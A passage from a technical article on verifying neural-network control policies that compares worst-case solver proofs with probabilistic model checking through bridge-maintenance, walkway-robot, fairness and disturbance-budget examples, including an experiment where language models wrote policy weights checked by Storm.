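| A bridge fails | 3.55% | 27,856 | 51.1 |
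| A bridge reaches critical condition | 11.9% | 13,766 | 20.1 |
| A bridge reaches poor condition | 36.2% | 5,174 | 6.5 |
| The budget runs out | 0.000117% | 27,033 | 56.6 |

The chains differ in size because the builder stops wherever the answer is settled. For example, once a bridge is in poor condition, nothing later in that run can change the answer to the third question.

The budget result of about one in a million is affected only by rounding errors, even though it is close to Storm's default precision. The state includes the current year, so a run can never return to an earlier state before it ends, and value iteration therefore converges fully after about twenty rounds.

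For each of the four events, the analysis of the full MDP found that some policy could avoid it with certainty. So in the model, the 3.55% risk of failure comes from the trained policy's decisions, whereas the sepsis deaths were unavoidable. A developer can compare the policy's result with the best possible one in this way to see whether more training could help.

Gross also tested whether the policy neglects maintenance near the end of the 20 years, since later failures would not affect its reward. He changed the network's input so that it always indicated the last four years, and rebuilt the chain. The probability of failure rose from 3.55% to 7.54%, which suggests that the policy maintains the bridges less carefully near the end.

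These figures describe the model and do not predict what will happen to real bridges. Gross took the deterioration rates for the middle conditions from earlier research and invented the rest. Storm's calculation is equally precise for measured and invented probabilities, and errors in either carry over to the result.

### Policies written by language models

COOL-MC only needs the network's action in each state, so it does not matter how the network got its weights. In his study of weight-space programming, Gross had two large language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, write all the weights of small policy networks without training the networks. Each language model worked from a PRISM model of the environment and a PCTL formula. Storm then checked the policy, and if it violated the formula, the language model received the computed probability and examples of the policy's actions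 to help it revise the weights.

The main experiment had 18 runs on three environments: a frozen lake of 16 tiles, a taxi that must complete two jobs without running out of fuel, and a simple stock market. In all 18, the first network already achieved the best possible probability. This is 1 for the taxi and the stock market, and 0.822 for the lake, because even an optimal policy can fail on the slippery ice.

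A separate experiment added the safety requirement that, until the taxi has completed both jobs, it must never have fewer than 4 units of fuel while carrying a passenger. In one run, the first network satisfied this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. The language model then revised the weights using a list of the mistakes. This raised the share of states with an optimal action to 98.4% but reduced the probability of satisfying the requirement to 0. One round of feedback from Storm restored that probability to 1.

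The accuracy score is a poor substitute for checking whole runs because it counts correct decisions equally across all states, including those that the policy never visits. A policy can therefore be wrong in most states without any effect on its runs. But a single wrong action can make every run fail if it occurs in a state that every run passes through.

A model-checking result has a similar limit, because it covers only the states in the chain. All six taxi policies from the main experiment passed the check for two jobs, but that check ended before a third job could begin. When Gross gave the policies a third job, four completed it with probability 1 and two with probability 0.

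### Randomised policies

For a randomised policy, the induced chain weights the outcomes of each action by π(a | s), the probability that the policy picks action a in state s:

P(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′)

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) illustrates this with a small grid. In its first state, the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3 and "down" with probability 0.7. "Up" leads to the second state with probability 0.2, and "down" never does. The chain therefore moves from the first state to the second with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

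The builder has to follow every action with positive probability, which makes the chain larger. A cheaper shortcut is to follow only the most likely action in each state, as COOL-MC originally did. Gross and Spieker compared the two on several games:

| Game and event | Most likely action only | All possible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crossing the road safely | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) |
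| Avoidance: collision within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) |
| Crazy Climber: any collision | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) |

In Crazy Climber, where the player climbs a wall while objects fall, the shortcut reports no risk for a policy that is certain to collide. The property has no time limit, so a likely explanation, as with the walkway, is that the policy always has some chance of making a dangerous move and therefore eventually makes one. The shortcut is correct if the deployed system always takes the most likely action. The chain should therefore be built with the same rule that the deployed policy uses to pick its actions.

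### Why states matter more than neurons

The solver-based proof for Aurora in poor network conditions took about 4.5 hours, although the network has only 48 ReLUs. The sepsis and bridge policies each have four layers of 512 neurons, and COOL-MC checks them in seconds or minutes. The difference is that a solver has to reason about the network's output for a whole range of inputs, while COOL-MC only runs the network on one known state at a time. If a network takes twice as long to run, this part of the work takes only twice as long. Storm never receives the network, only the finished chain. (Other methods make the network part of the model itself, and for them its size matters again.)

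Running the network still takes time. In Gross and Spieker's experiments, almost all the time went into building the chain rather than the calculation afterwards. For Crazy Climber, Storm built and checked the full MDP without the policy in 0.4 seconds, compared with 1,313 seconds for the policy's chain. But checking the full MDP shows what the worst possible policy would do, not what the trained policy would do.

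The number of reachable states is the harder limit, because it can grow exponentially with the number of components. Three bridges with ten conditions each have 1,000 combinations, and ten bridges would have 10 billion. More states also become reachable if the policy is randomised or the environment has more possible outcomes. Following one policy helps only if that policy avoids a large part of the model, and the sepsis policy reached every state.

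Storm can make the model smaller by merging states with equivalent behaviour. On the walkway, offsets 0 and 1 lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, so Storm can merge them. In Orchard, which has about 22,500 states, merging removes 95% of them. Storm can also store the transitions in a compressed form called a decision diagram, which represents Orchard's nearly 45,000 transitions with 946 nodes.

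The method also needs a list of states, so a position or speed that can take any real value must be rounded to a grid or handled another way. As with the weather on the walkway, any history the policy uses must become part of the state, which multiplies the number of states again.

### Estimating the risk from sampled runs

When the chain is too large to build, statistical model checking can estimate the probability by simulating many independent runs of the policy in the model and counting how many satisfy the property. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes deep statistical model checking, a version in which the network picks the action at each step. As in COOL-MC, the network's inner workings do not matter, but the method needs a formal model of the environment that a computer can run. According to *How to Certify Machine Learning Based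 Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), its developers tested it on a driving task in which a car has to reach a finish line without hitting a wall.

The result is an estimate with a margin of error ε and a confidence level 1 − δ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a number of runs N that is always sufficient:

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

To estimate the walkway's 0.98% risk to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence, we set ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, which gives about 1.8 million runs. Fewer runs would be enough if we already knew that the risk was small. The number of runs given by the formula doesn't depend on the number of states, so it is the same for a walkway with four states and a model with billions. But ten times the precision requires a hundred times as many runs.

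Rare events are especially difficult to estimate by simulation. The bridge policy exhausts its budget in about one of every 855,000 runs, so a simulation of 100,000 runs would probably contain no such case. We could then conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability is below about 0.003%, which is roughly 25 times the value Storm calculated. Properties without a time limit are also difficult to estimate, because every simulated run has to stop at some point. If each run of the walkway ended after 100 steps, about 99% would contain no fall, although every robot that keeps walking eventually falls.

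## What does each result guarantee, and when do the two agree?

A solver's verdict and a computed probability describe the same system, and in some cases one follows from the other. The simplest case is a worst-case proof. Suppose a solver returns UNSAT for every run of at most k steps, with each disturbance free to take any value in a set D. The probability of a violation within k steps is then zero under every distribution on D. The proof has three steps:

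1. With a fixed policy and starting state, the disturbances w₀, …, wₖ₋₁ determine the whole run.
2. Let F be the set of disturbance sequences that lead to a violation. UNSAT means that F is empty.
3. Every probability distribution gives the empty set a probability of zero.

The argument doesn't require the disturbances to be independent. The probability of a violation is still zero if gusts come in spells, depend on the robot's offset or grow more frequent in winter. If k-induction has proved safety for runs of any length, F is empty for every length, so the probability is zero on infinite runs too.

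Chatterjee and Piterman (2018), in *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games*, call a property "sure" if all runs meet it and "almost-sure" if it holds with probability 1. Every sure property is also almost-sure. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Fairness in Continuous-State Systems*, prove this for practically any property of whole runs, including liveness. The solver's proof for Aurora therefore also shows that, with probability 1, Aurora raises its rate at least once in every two decisions as long as network conditions stay excellent, whatever the pattern of the competing traffic.

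The guarantee depends on the disturbances staying in D. If they leave D with probability at most q in each step, they leave it at least once in n steps with probability at most n·q, so the risk of a violation is also at most n·q. For example, the walkway robot never falls if no gust is stronger than 1. If stronger gusts occur with probability at most one in a million per step, its risk of falling within 10,000 steps is at most 1%. This holds even if strong gusts tend to cluster, because the bound adds up the risks of the individual steps.

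### When a counterexample has positive probability

The converse also holds for a finite Markov chain. The probability of ever reaching a bad state is positive exactly when some path of positive-probability steps leads from the initial state to a bad state.

If a path s₀, s₁, …, sₙ leads to a bad state and each of its steps has positive probability, the probability that a run starts with that path is P(s₀, s₁) · P(s₁, s₂) · … · P(sₙ₋₁, sₙ). This is positive because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers. If there is no such path, every finite path to a bad state contains a step of probability zero, and so has probability zero. There are only countably many finite paths, so the probability of reaching a bad state is also zero.

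On the walkway, the path from 0 to 2 to 3 has probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The result is positive for any gust probability above zero, so the model checker can decide whether the risk is zero by graph search alone, whereas a computed value of 0.000000 may only mean that the risk is smaller than the precision of the calculation.

The proof relies on safety violations being finite. *Fairness and promptness in Muller formulas* (2022) applies the same idea to a class of properties whose counterexamples can always be described by a finite path. These properties hold on every run exactly when they hold with probability 1.

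The equivalence can fail for two reasons. First, the solver's transition relation may contain steps that have probability zero in the Markov chain, for instance because it over-approximates the environment. Second, the chance of a gust may depend on earlier wind that the states do not record. Suppose that gusts occur in 1% of steps but never twice in a row. A solver that allows a gust at every step still finds the two-gust fall, although its probability is zero. Such correlation therefore does not invalidate an UNSAT result, but it can make a SAT result misleading.

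### Continuous noise

If gusts can have any strength in an interval, a bad run may exist and still have probability zero. Suppose each gust on the walkway is equally likely to have any strength between 0 and 2. The solver can still find a run in which the robot falls in two steps, with w₀ = w₁ = 2 and an offset of exactly 3. If either gust is weaker, the robot stays upright for both steps. A random gust has probability zero of being exactly 2, so a fall within two steps has probability zero.

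After a third step, the robot is at offset 3 or more if w₀ + w₁ + w₂ ≥ 5. The sum can be at most 6, so the robot still gets that far if the three gusts together fall short of their maximum by up to 1. The probability of this is 1/48, or about 2.1%. The solver returns SAT for both two and three steps, but only the three-step result corresponds to a real risk.

We can tell the two cases apart by querying the solver for a fall with a small margin, such as an offset of at least 3.01. This query is UNSAT for two steps and SAT for three. If the next state depends continuously on the disturbances, a run that exceeds the limit by some margin still fails after small changes to each gust. Together, these nearby gust sequences have positive probability if every small range of gust strengths does. The test is less reliable for a policy that chooses from a list of actions, because a tiny change in its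 input can switch it to a different action. A counterexample might exist only when two actions are exactly tied.

A system that is safe only because of this exception has no room for error. If gusts could reach 2.01 instead of 2, the two-step fall would have positive probability. Treating such a system as unsafe usually loses little.

### How likely is the counterexample?

Even when a counterexample has positive probability, the solver gives no indication of how large that probability is. The two-gust counterexample on the walkway is the same for every gust probability above zero, but the expected time to a fall, (1 + p)/p², varies enormously:

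| Gust probability p | Solver's result | Expected steps to a fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | SAT, two gusts in a row | about 14 |
| 0.01 | SAT, two gusts in a row | 10,100 |
| 0.000001 | SAT, two gusts in a row | about 1 trillion |

At one step per second, the robot in the first row falls after about 15 seconds on average, and the robot in the last row falls after more than 30,000 years.

Multiplying the probabilities along the counterexample gives only a lower bound on the total risk of failure. The solver returns one bad run, not necessarily the most likely, and there may be many others. For example, the probability of two gusts at the very start is 0.01%, but the robot's risk of falling within 100 steps is 0.98%, almost a hundred times as high.

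Marzari and colleagues see the same limit in checks of a policy's individual decisions, where a yes-or-no verdict does not give the size or probability of the unsafe region. They also warn that worst-case methods tend either to miss rare events over long runs or to exaggerate them greatly. A developer fixing a policy may still prefer the counterexample, because it shows a concrete sequence of events leading to the failure, but needs a probability to decide whether the failure is tolerable.

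### Returning to the line

For liveness, the two treatments can disagree even in a system with four states. Suppose a gust has just pushed the walkway robot to offset 2, and the claim is that it eventually returns to its line, at offset 0. The claim fails if the robot falls or if it stays upright but never returns. In the lasso described earlier, a gust at every second step keeps the robot alternating between offsets 2 and 1, so it never returns. The worst-case check therefore fails, and it would fail even if we counted a fall as an acceptable outcome.

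In the probabilistic model, let r₂ and r₁ be the probabilities of regaining the line before falling from offsets 2 and 1. A calm step from 2 leads to 1, and a gust from 2 causes a fall. A calm step from 1 leads to the line, and a gust leads back to 2. Therefore

r₂ = 0.99r₁
r₁ = 0.99 + 0.01r₂

The solution is r₂ = 0.9801/0.9901, or about 0.9899. The same method gives a probability of 0.0101 for falling first. The two add up to 1, so the run that alternates forever has a probability of exactly zero. Each round of that run needs a calm step followed by a gust, which has probability 0.0099, so the probability of five rounds in succession is below one in ten billion, and it approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. The finite-path proof does not apply to this run, because no finite part of it violates the liveness claim.

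A standard result about finite Markov chains explains both outcomes. A bottom strongly connected component is a set of states that a run cannot leave and in which every state can be reached from every other. *The Satisfiability Problem for Unbounded Fragments of Probabilistic CTL* (2018) states that a run enters such a set with probability 1 and then visits each of its states infinitely often. On the walkway, the only such set consists of offset 3, so with probability 1 the robot eventually falls and never recovers.

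Suppose that a calm step always follows a gust, while any other step still brings a gust with probability 0.01. The robot can no longer fall, and it never leaves offsets 0, 1 and 2. It therefore returns to its line again and again with probability 1. After a gust, it is back within two steps with probability 99% and within four with probability 99.99%. The worst-case check of the same claim still fails because of the lasso.

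### Fairness

This problem predates the verification of neural networks. When several programs share a processor, a worst-case scheduler can never run one of them, so most liveness claims fail. The usual fix is to assume fairness, which excludes runs in which the scheduler passes over some option forever.

Van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018) compare many versions of the fairness assumption in *Progress, Justness and Fairness*. Each version starts with a list of tasks, where a task is a set of transitions. Under weak fairness, a task must occur infinitely often if it is possible in every state from some point on. Under strong fairness, a task must occur infinitely often if it keeps becoming possible, even with interruptions.

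Whether fairness excludes the alternating run on the walkway depends on the type of fairness and the choice of tasks. In the version where a calm step always follows a gust, the transition from offset 1 to offset 0 is possible only at every second step of the run. If that transition is the task, weak fairness does not exclude the run, but strong fairness does, because the transition becomes possible infinitely often and never happens. If the only tasks are "calm step" and "gust", even strong fairness allows the run, since both keep occurring.

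For finite systems, van Glabbeek and Höfner show that strong fairness of individual transitions is essentially equivalent to assigning each transition some positive probability and ignoring runs of total probability zero. A verifier can therefore prove that a system reaches its goal with probability 1 without knowing any of the probabilities. *Interactive verification of Markov chains* (2012) reduces this to a graph search that checks whether every state the system can reach before the goal still has a path to the goal. The walkway with a calm step after every gust passes this test. The original walkway fails because no path leads from a fall back to the line.

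The equivalence can fail for claims about the order of events. Suppose someone tosses a coin forever, and the model has one state with two transitions, heads and tails. The run that alternates between heads and tails is strongly fair because it takes both transitions infinitely often. But it never contains two heads in a row, whereas a random sequence of tosses does with probability 1. Adding the previous toss to the state solves the problem, because "heads after heads" then becomes a separate transition. Nazeri and colleagues cite research on automated planning that also found that the two notions of fairness agree for reaching a goal but can differ for more complex goals over time.

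Fairness also has no effect on safety. Any finite sequence of gusts can begin a fair run, so a fair wind can still knock the robot over. Fairness sets no deadline either. The wind may keep the robot off its line for a million rounds and still be fair, provided the calm steps come eventually. A guarantee that relies on fairness is therefore weaker than Aurora's liveness proofs, which set a limit of two or five decisions and need no fairness assumption.

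The fairness assumption may also be false. Van Glabbeek and Höfner stress that a liveness proof of this kind is conditional on that assumption, and that careless use of fairness can produce false results. Strong fairness holds with probability 1 for physical noise that keeps varying independently, but it may not hold for a passer-by who keeps stepping into the robot's path.

### Fairness with continuous noise

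The standard definition doesn't work when there are infinitely many possible next states. Each state then typically has probability zero, so it makes no sense to require a run to visit all of them. Nazeri and colleagues replace single states with small regions. Their "topological fairness" requires a run to enter a region infinitely often if that region lies entirely within the set of possible next states infinitely often.

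In one example, the next state is a random number between −1 and 1, whatever the current state, and the target is the interval from 0 to 1/2. An adversary choosing the next state can pick −1 every time, so the run never reaches the target. This run is unfair because the next state could always fall in a region inside the target but never does. Every fair run reaches the target, and a random run reaches it with probability 1.

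Their other example is a walk that starts at 0, adds a random number between −0.1 and 0.5 at each step, and has to reach the interval from 0.5 to 2. The average step is 0.2, so the walk drifts upwards, and no step is long enough to jump over the target. The walk therefore reaches the target with probability 1. But if an adversary always chooses −0.1, the walk moves away from the target forever. This run counts as fair because the walk leaves every region behind, so no region remains available infinitely often.

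In such systems, knowing which outcomes are possible is no longer enough to decide whether something happens with probability 1. If the steps still ranged from −0.1 to 0.5 but were usually close to −0.1, the average step could be negative, and the walk might never reach the target. A proof that covers every fair run is still valid for the random system. If the proof fails, the property may still hold with probability 1, but we need the probabilities to determine whether it does.

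### The length of the run

A k-induction proof covers runs of any length, but a probability is only meaningful with a time limit. The walkway robot's risk is 0.98% over 100 steps and 63% over 10,000, with the same policy and wind.

*A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) discusses a bound based on a stochastic barrier function B, which gives every state a score of at least 0 and every unsafe state a score of at least 1. Suppose the score is at most η at the start, and its expected increase in one step from any safe state is at most β. The probability of a violation within H steps is then at most η + βH, so the bound rises by β with each additional step.

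For the walkway, we can set B to 0 at offsets 0 and 1, to 0.0099 at offset 2 and to 1 for a fall. B's expected increase is 0.01 × 0.0099 = 0.000099 from offset 0 or 1, and 0.01 − 0.0099 = 0.0001 from offset 2. With η = 0 and β = 0.0001, the bound for 100 steps is 1%, close to the exact 0.98%. For 10,000 steps the bound is 100%, so we learn nothing from it.

On an endless run, even a tiny risk of failure becomes a certainty if it never drops below a fixed positive level. From any upright position, the robot has at least a 0.0001 probability of falling within the next two steps. Its probability of staying upright for 2n steps is therefore at most 0.9999ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows.

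In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) prove a general version for systems with continuous dynamics. They assume that the safe region and the disturbance set are closed and bounded, that the disturbances are independent and identically distributed, and that every small neighbourhood within the disturbance set has positive probability. Under these assumptions, some state has a positive probability of staying safe forever exactly when the safe region contains a robust invariant set, which is a non-empty set of states that the system cannot leave under any permitted disturbance.

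If such a set exists, the system is certain to stay safe once it is inside. If none exists, then from every state in the safe region, some sequence of disturbances leads out. Because the region is closed and bounded, there are a fixed N and q > 0 such that the system leaves within N steps with probability at least q, wherever in the region it starts. The chance of staying safe through n blocks of N steps is at most (1 − q)ⁿ, which goes to zero, as on the walkway. The system can therefore stay safe forever with positive probability only if part of the state space is safe in the worst case.

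Laurenti and Lahijanian make the same distinction. If there is a region that the system never leaves (an invariant set), the probability of staying safe forever equals the probability of reaching that region safely. If there is no such region, the probability is zero, as when Gaussian noise, which has no maximum strength, is added to the state. Suppose the walkway leads to a sheltered building that the robot reaches after 100 steps if it is still upright. Its probability of never falling is then about 99.02%. Wu and colleagues also divide the task this way, using a worst-case calculation to find the invariant set and sampled disturbances to bound the probability of reaching it.

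A failure that is certain on an endless run may still not matter in practice. Suppose gusts have strength 1.2 and probability 0.01. No invariant set exists within the robot's safe offsets, because ten gusts in a row can make the robot fall even if it starts on its line. It will therefore fall eventually with probability 1, but the expected wait is around 10²⁰ steps, or more than a trillion years at one step per second. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) argues that limited time spans matter more in practice, since most real systems operate for a bounded time.

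The result for an endless run is also very sensitive to the model. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) points out that a bound on the error in one step does not generally carry over to infinitely many steps. For example, the long-run risk on the original walkway is 0 if there are no gusts, but 1 if gusts of strength 2 occur with a probability of one in a million. Over 100 steps, the risks in these two models differ by only about one in ten billion. A probability for the system's actual working life is therefore usually more informative than one for an endless run.

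The table lists what each type of result guarantees. All the rows assume that the model contains the policy as deployed.

| Result | Assumptions | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSAT for runs of up to k steps | Disturbances stay in the stated set | The probability of a violation within k steps is zero under every distribution on the set | Safety after step k |
| Safety proof by k-induction | Disturbances always stay in the stated set | The probability of a violation is zero on runs of any length | That the system reaches its goal |
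| SAT for safety, finite Markov chain | The solver allows only steps with positive probability in the chain | The probability of a violation is positive | How large it is |
| SAT for safety, continuous noise | The run obeys the model's constraints | A permitted run fails | That such failures have positive probability |
| Endless counterexample to liveness | The environment may repeat the same choices forever | Success is not guaranteed on every run | That the system fails with positive probability |
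| Proof of reaching a goal under strong fairness, finite Markov chain | Fairness applies to individual transitions with positive probability | The system reaches the goal with probability 1 | A deadline, or success against an opponent |
| Computed probability of a violation within n steps | The stated probabilities and any independence assumptions are correct | The risk over n steps, up to numerical error | The risk over a longer run or under different probabilities |
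| Probability 1 of a violation on an endless run | The same probabilities apply forever | The system almost surely fails at some point | That it fails within its working life |

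## When does the worst-case answer become useless?

A worst-case result is useful if it separates good policies from bad ones. On the walkway, the solver returned SAT whether falls were frequent or almost impossible. Uninformative results are most likely when small disturbances can add up over many steps, when the noise has no upper limit, or when a failure needs a long series of rare events. How strongly the policy corrects its errors also matters a lot.

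### Noise that adds up

Suppose a robot drives along a straight path and never corrects its course. In each step, a push moves it left or right by at most w. In the worst case, every push has full strength and the same direction, so the robot is nw away from the path after n steps.

If the pushes are independent and average zero, most of them cancel out. The variance of one push is at most w², and the variances of independent pushes add up. The variance after n steps is therefore at most nw², and the standard deviation is at most w√n. Hoeffding's inequality also limits the probability of a large offset S:

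P(|S| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−t² / (2nw²))

Let n = 100 and w = 1, and suppose the robot leaves the path at an offset of 40. The solver returns SAT because 40 pushes in the same direction are enough. But the probability of an offset of 40 or more is at most 2e⁻⁸, or about 0.0007. The same bound applies to the largest offset in the run, so the robot stays on the path for all 100 steps with probability at least 99.93%.

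| Steps n | Worst case | Largest possible standard deviation | Hoeffding's limit at 99.9% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 12.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 123 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 390 |

For runs of up to 15 steps, the worst-case limit is tighter than the probabilistic one. At 10,000 steps, it is about 26 times as wide. Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2024), in *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, derive the same two growth rates for nonlinear systems in which a step may preserve the distance between two states but never increase it. Their result covers sub-Gaussian noise, which has an average of zero and tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian (normal) distribution.

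The pushes tend to cancel out only if they average zero and are independent. If they average μ instead, the offset after n pushes drifts by about nμ, which grows in proportion to n just as the worst case does. Now suppose the pushes average zero but are correlated, so that each has strength 1 and goes in the same direction as the previous one with probability 0.95. Left and right are still equally common overall, but the standard deviation of the offset after 100 steps rises from 10 to about 41, and the offset is 40 or more in over a third of runs. A verifier who wrongly assumed independence would have reported a risk of at most 0.07%.

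### Policies that correct their errors

If the policy steers back towards the line, each push matters less as time passes. A simple model is

x′ = ax + v, with |v| ≤ w

where a is the fraction of the offset that remains after the correction, and v is the new push. Starting from 0, the worst case is w + aw + a²w + …, which never exceeds w/(1 − a), however long the run. If the pushes are independent with standard deviation s, the variance approaches s²(1 + a² + a⁴ + …) = s²/(1 − a²). The worst case divided by the standard deviation is therefore

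(w/s) · √((1 + a)/(1 − a))

For a single push this ratio is w/s, so the square root measures how much more conservative the worst-case answer becomes over a long run. The table gives the values for pushes of exactly 1 in either direction, where w/s = 1.

| Fraction of the offset that remains, a | Worst case | Standard deviation in the long run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.15 | 1.7 |
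| 0.9 | 10 | 2.29 | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7.09 | 14.1 |
| 1 (no correction) | no limit | no limit | √n after n steps |

With a = 0.5 and both directions equally likely, the offset eventually spreads evenly between −2 and 2. Its size exceeds 1.9 in about 5% of steps, so a SAT result for a limit of 1.9 identifies a common failure. With a = 0.99, the solver also returns SAT for a limit of 50, but the probability of exceeding that limit at any given step is at most about 3 in 100 billion. A strongly correcting policy can therefore keep the worst-case answer informative, even on endless runs.

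The worst-case limit also proves safety for runs of any length. If |x| ≤ w/(1 − a), then |x′| ≤ aw/(1 − a) + w = w/(1 − a), so no permitted push can move the robot out of this range. The range is a robust invariant set, and Wu and colleagues showed that without one, a system has no chance of staying safe forever. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a neural network verifier, extends the idea to neural network policies, using the set of all states where a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy score, is below a chosen level.

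The walkway policy corrects by a fixed 1 instead of a fraction of the offset, so its worst-case offset has a fixed limit when gusts have strength 1 but grows without limit when they are any stronger.

### Noise without a limit

Engineers often model noise as Gaussian, which gives a positive probability to every interval, however far from zero. Liu and colleagues point out that a system's reachable set can then be the whole state space. If a query lets the noise take any real value, the solver returns SAT for almost every safety claim, whatever the policy does. The exceptions are claims about parts of the state that the noise cannot change enough to cause a violation, for instance because a mechanical stop limits movement.

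*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives a small example. A policy can set the state to any value, but Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 then shifts it, and the state has to stay between −1 and 1. Even with the best choice, which is always 0, the noise takes the state out of range with a probability of about 32% per step, and only about 2% of runs stay in range for ten steps.

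If we reduce the standard deviation to 0.1, the probability of failure drops to about 10⁻²³ per step. The solver returns SAT in both cases, with a single large noise value as the counterexample.

Physical disturbances have limits, but a disturbance set that extends to the true limit can be almost as unhelpful as an unbounded one. Modares, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* that a disturbance set has to include the rare outliers in recorded data, which often makes the results too conservative. If a site has one violent gust a year, a set that includes it usually allows such a gust at every step.

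### Failures that need many rare events

Suppose a failure needs m gusts in a row, and each step brings a gust with probability p, independently of the others. The average wait until the failure is (1 − pᵐ)/((1 − p)pᵐ) steps, which for m = 2 equals the walkway's (1 + p)/p². With p = 0.01 and one step per second, the wait grows very quickly with m:

| Gusts in a row needed | Probability of that many in a row | Average wait |
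|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 2.8 hours |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 12 days |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 320 years |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 3 trillion years |

Once the query covers enough steps, the solver returns SAT for every row. The modeller can still find the smallest number of gusts that can cause a failure by limiting the total number of gusts in the query and raising the limit until the result changes from UNSAT to SAT. A failure that needs ten gusts is less urgent than one that needs two, as long as the gusts are roughly independent. But in a storm, a tenth gust may be almost as likely as the second.

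### Loose bounds on the network

A verifier may also fail to prove safety because it over-approximates the network or the dynamics. This problem has nothing to do with the disturbance set and can occur without any noise.

Suppose the offset is between −1 and 1, and the policy subtracts half of it. The next offset is between −0.5 and 0.5. A method that tracks only intervals stores the offset as [−1, 1] and the correction as [−0.5, 0.5], adds them as if they were unrelated, and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps its interval is about [−58, 58], although the true offset is within 0.001 of zero.

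The usual remedy is to split the interval into smaller pieces and check each one separately. With 20 pieces of width 0.1, the bound after one step falls from 1.5 to 0.55. Marzari and colleagues describe this approach, known as branch and bound, and warn that it may need an exponential number of checks. They also describe a method for policies in a feedback loop. Its bounds become more conservative over longer runs, so splitting becomes more necessary and takes more computation. But splitting cannot reduce the worst case of 100 for the robot that never corrects its course, because the model allows 100 pushes in the same direction.

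A developer can often tell the two problems apart by replaying the counterexample with the actual policy and the disturbances the solver found. If the replay also fails, the failure is real within the model, and the developer needs a better policy or a more realistic disturbance set. If the replay is safe, the counterexample comes from the approximation, and refining the approximation may remove it.

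### Budgets and rate limits

A modeller can make a disturbance set more realistic by excluding implausible sequences, without giving a probability to every sequence. One way is to allow at most m gusts in any k consecutive steps. With bᵢ = 1 for a step with a gust and 0 otherwise, the constraint is

bᵢ + bᵢ₊₁ + … + bᵢ₊ₖ₋₁ ≤ m for every i

The earlier assumption that two gusts never come in a row is the case m = 1 and k = 2. Research on real-time computing uses similar limits for "weakly-hard" systems, which may miss a limited number of deadlines in any window. *SAW* (2020) presents a tool for analysing the safety of these systems.

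If gust probabilities are available, they can be used to bound the risk that a budget leaves out. A run of n steps has n − k + 1 windows of k steps, so the probability of exceeding the budget during the run is at most n − k + 1 times the probability of more than m gusts in one window. On the walkway with gusts of strength 1.5, the quickest fall needs four gusts in a row. The robot never falls while the gusts stay within any of the budgets in the table below, so its risk of falling is at most the probability of exceeding the budget. The table gives this bound for 1,000 steps with a gust probability of 0.01.

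| Budget | Upper bound on the risk of a fall |
|---|---|
| At most 2 gusts in any 10 steps | 11% |
| At most 3 gusts in any 10 steps | 0.2% |
| At most 3 gusts in any 5 steps | 0.005% |

The actual risk is about 0.001%. A well-chosen budget gives a bound within a factor of five of that, while a poor one overstates the risk by a factor of about ten thousand. Choosing a budget by intuition can also go wrong. For example, "at most 3 gusts in any 4 steps" rules out four gusts in a row, but the robot can still fall after three gusts, a calm step and three more gusts.

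*LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) sets a budget, D, for the total effort of the disturbances over a whole run, where the effort of a disturbance could be its absolute size. For each state, J is the smallest total effort that can cause a failure while the robot follows a fixed fallback policy. If J is at least D at the start, no series of disturbances with a total effort below D can cause a failure under the fallback policy. The robot can also use its normal policy while J is above D, provided that it switches to the fallback policy whenever J is D or less.

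J can be large even when an obstacle is close. A robot that has just passed a box and is moving away from it is hard to push into the box. A measure based only on distance would treat this state as dangerous and might make the robot stop or swerve for no reason.

So and colleagues compared safety filters, which override a robot's commands when they become dangerous, under short but strong disturbances. The filter based on J avoided every collision in the runs they display, while filters designed for a fixed maximum disturbance did not. Raising that maximum made those filters safer but also made them intervene more. The test somewhat favours the filter based on J, because the disturbances stayed within its budget but exceeded the maximum the other filters were designed for. The proof requires the exact J, but in practice a neural network trained by reinforcement learning approximates it.

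Over a long run, continual ordinary noise will eventually use up any fixed total budget. A total budget therefore suits a short mission or a brief disturbance better, while a budget per window is better for continuous operation.

A rate limit restricts how much the noise can change between steps, for example |vᵢ₊₁ − vᵢ| ≤ r. It helps most when the policy overshoots. If x′ = −0.93x + v, each correction carries the robot past its line, and the worst noise switches direction every step. Without a rate limit, the offset can approach w/(1 − 0.93), or about 14.3w. If the noise can change by at most 0.1w per step, and the offset and noise both start at zero, the offset stays below about 1.2w. But if x′ = 0.9x + v, the worst noise is a steady push in one direction, which can build gradually to full strength under a rate limit, so the offset can still approach 10w.

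### Cutting off the tails

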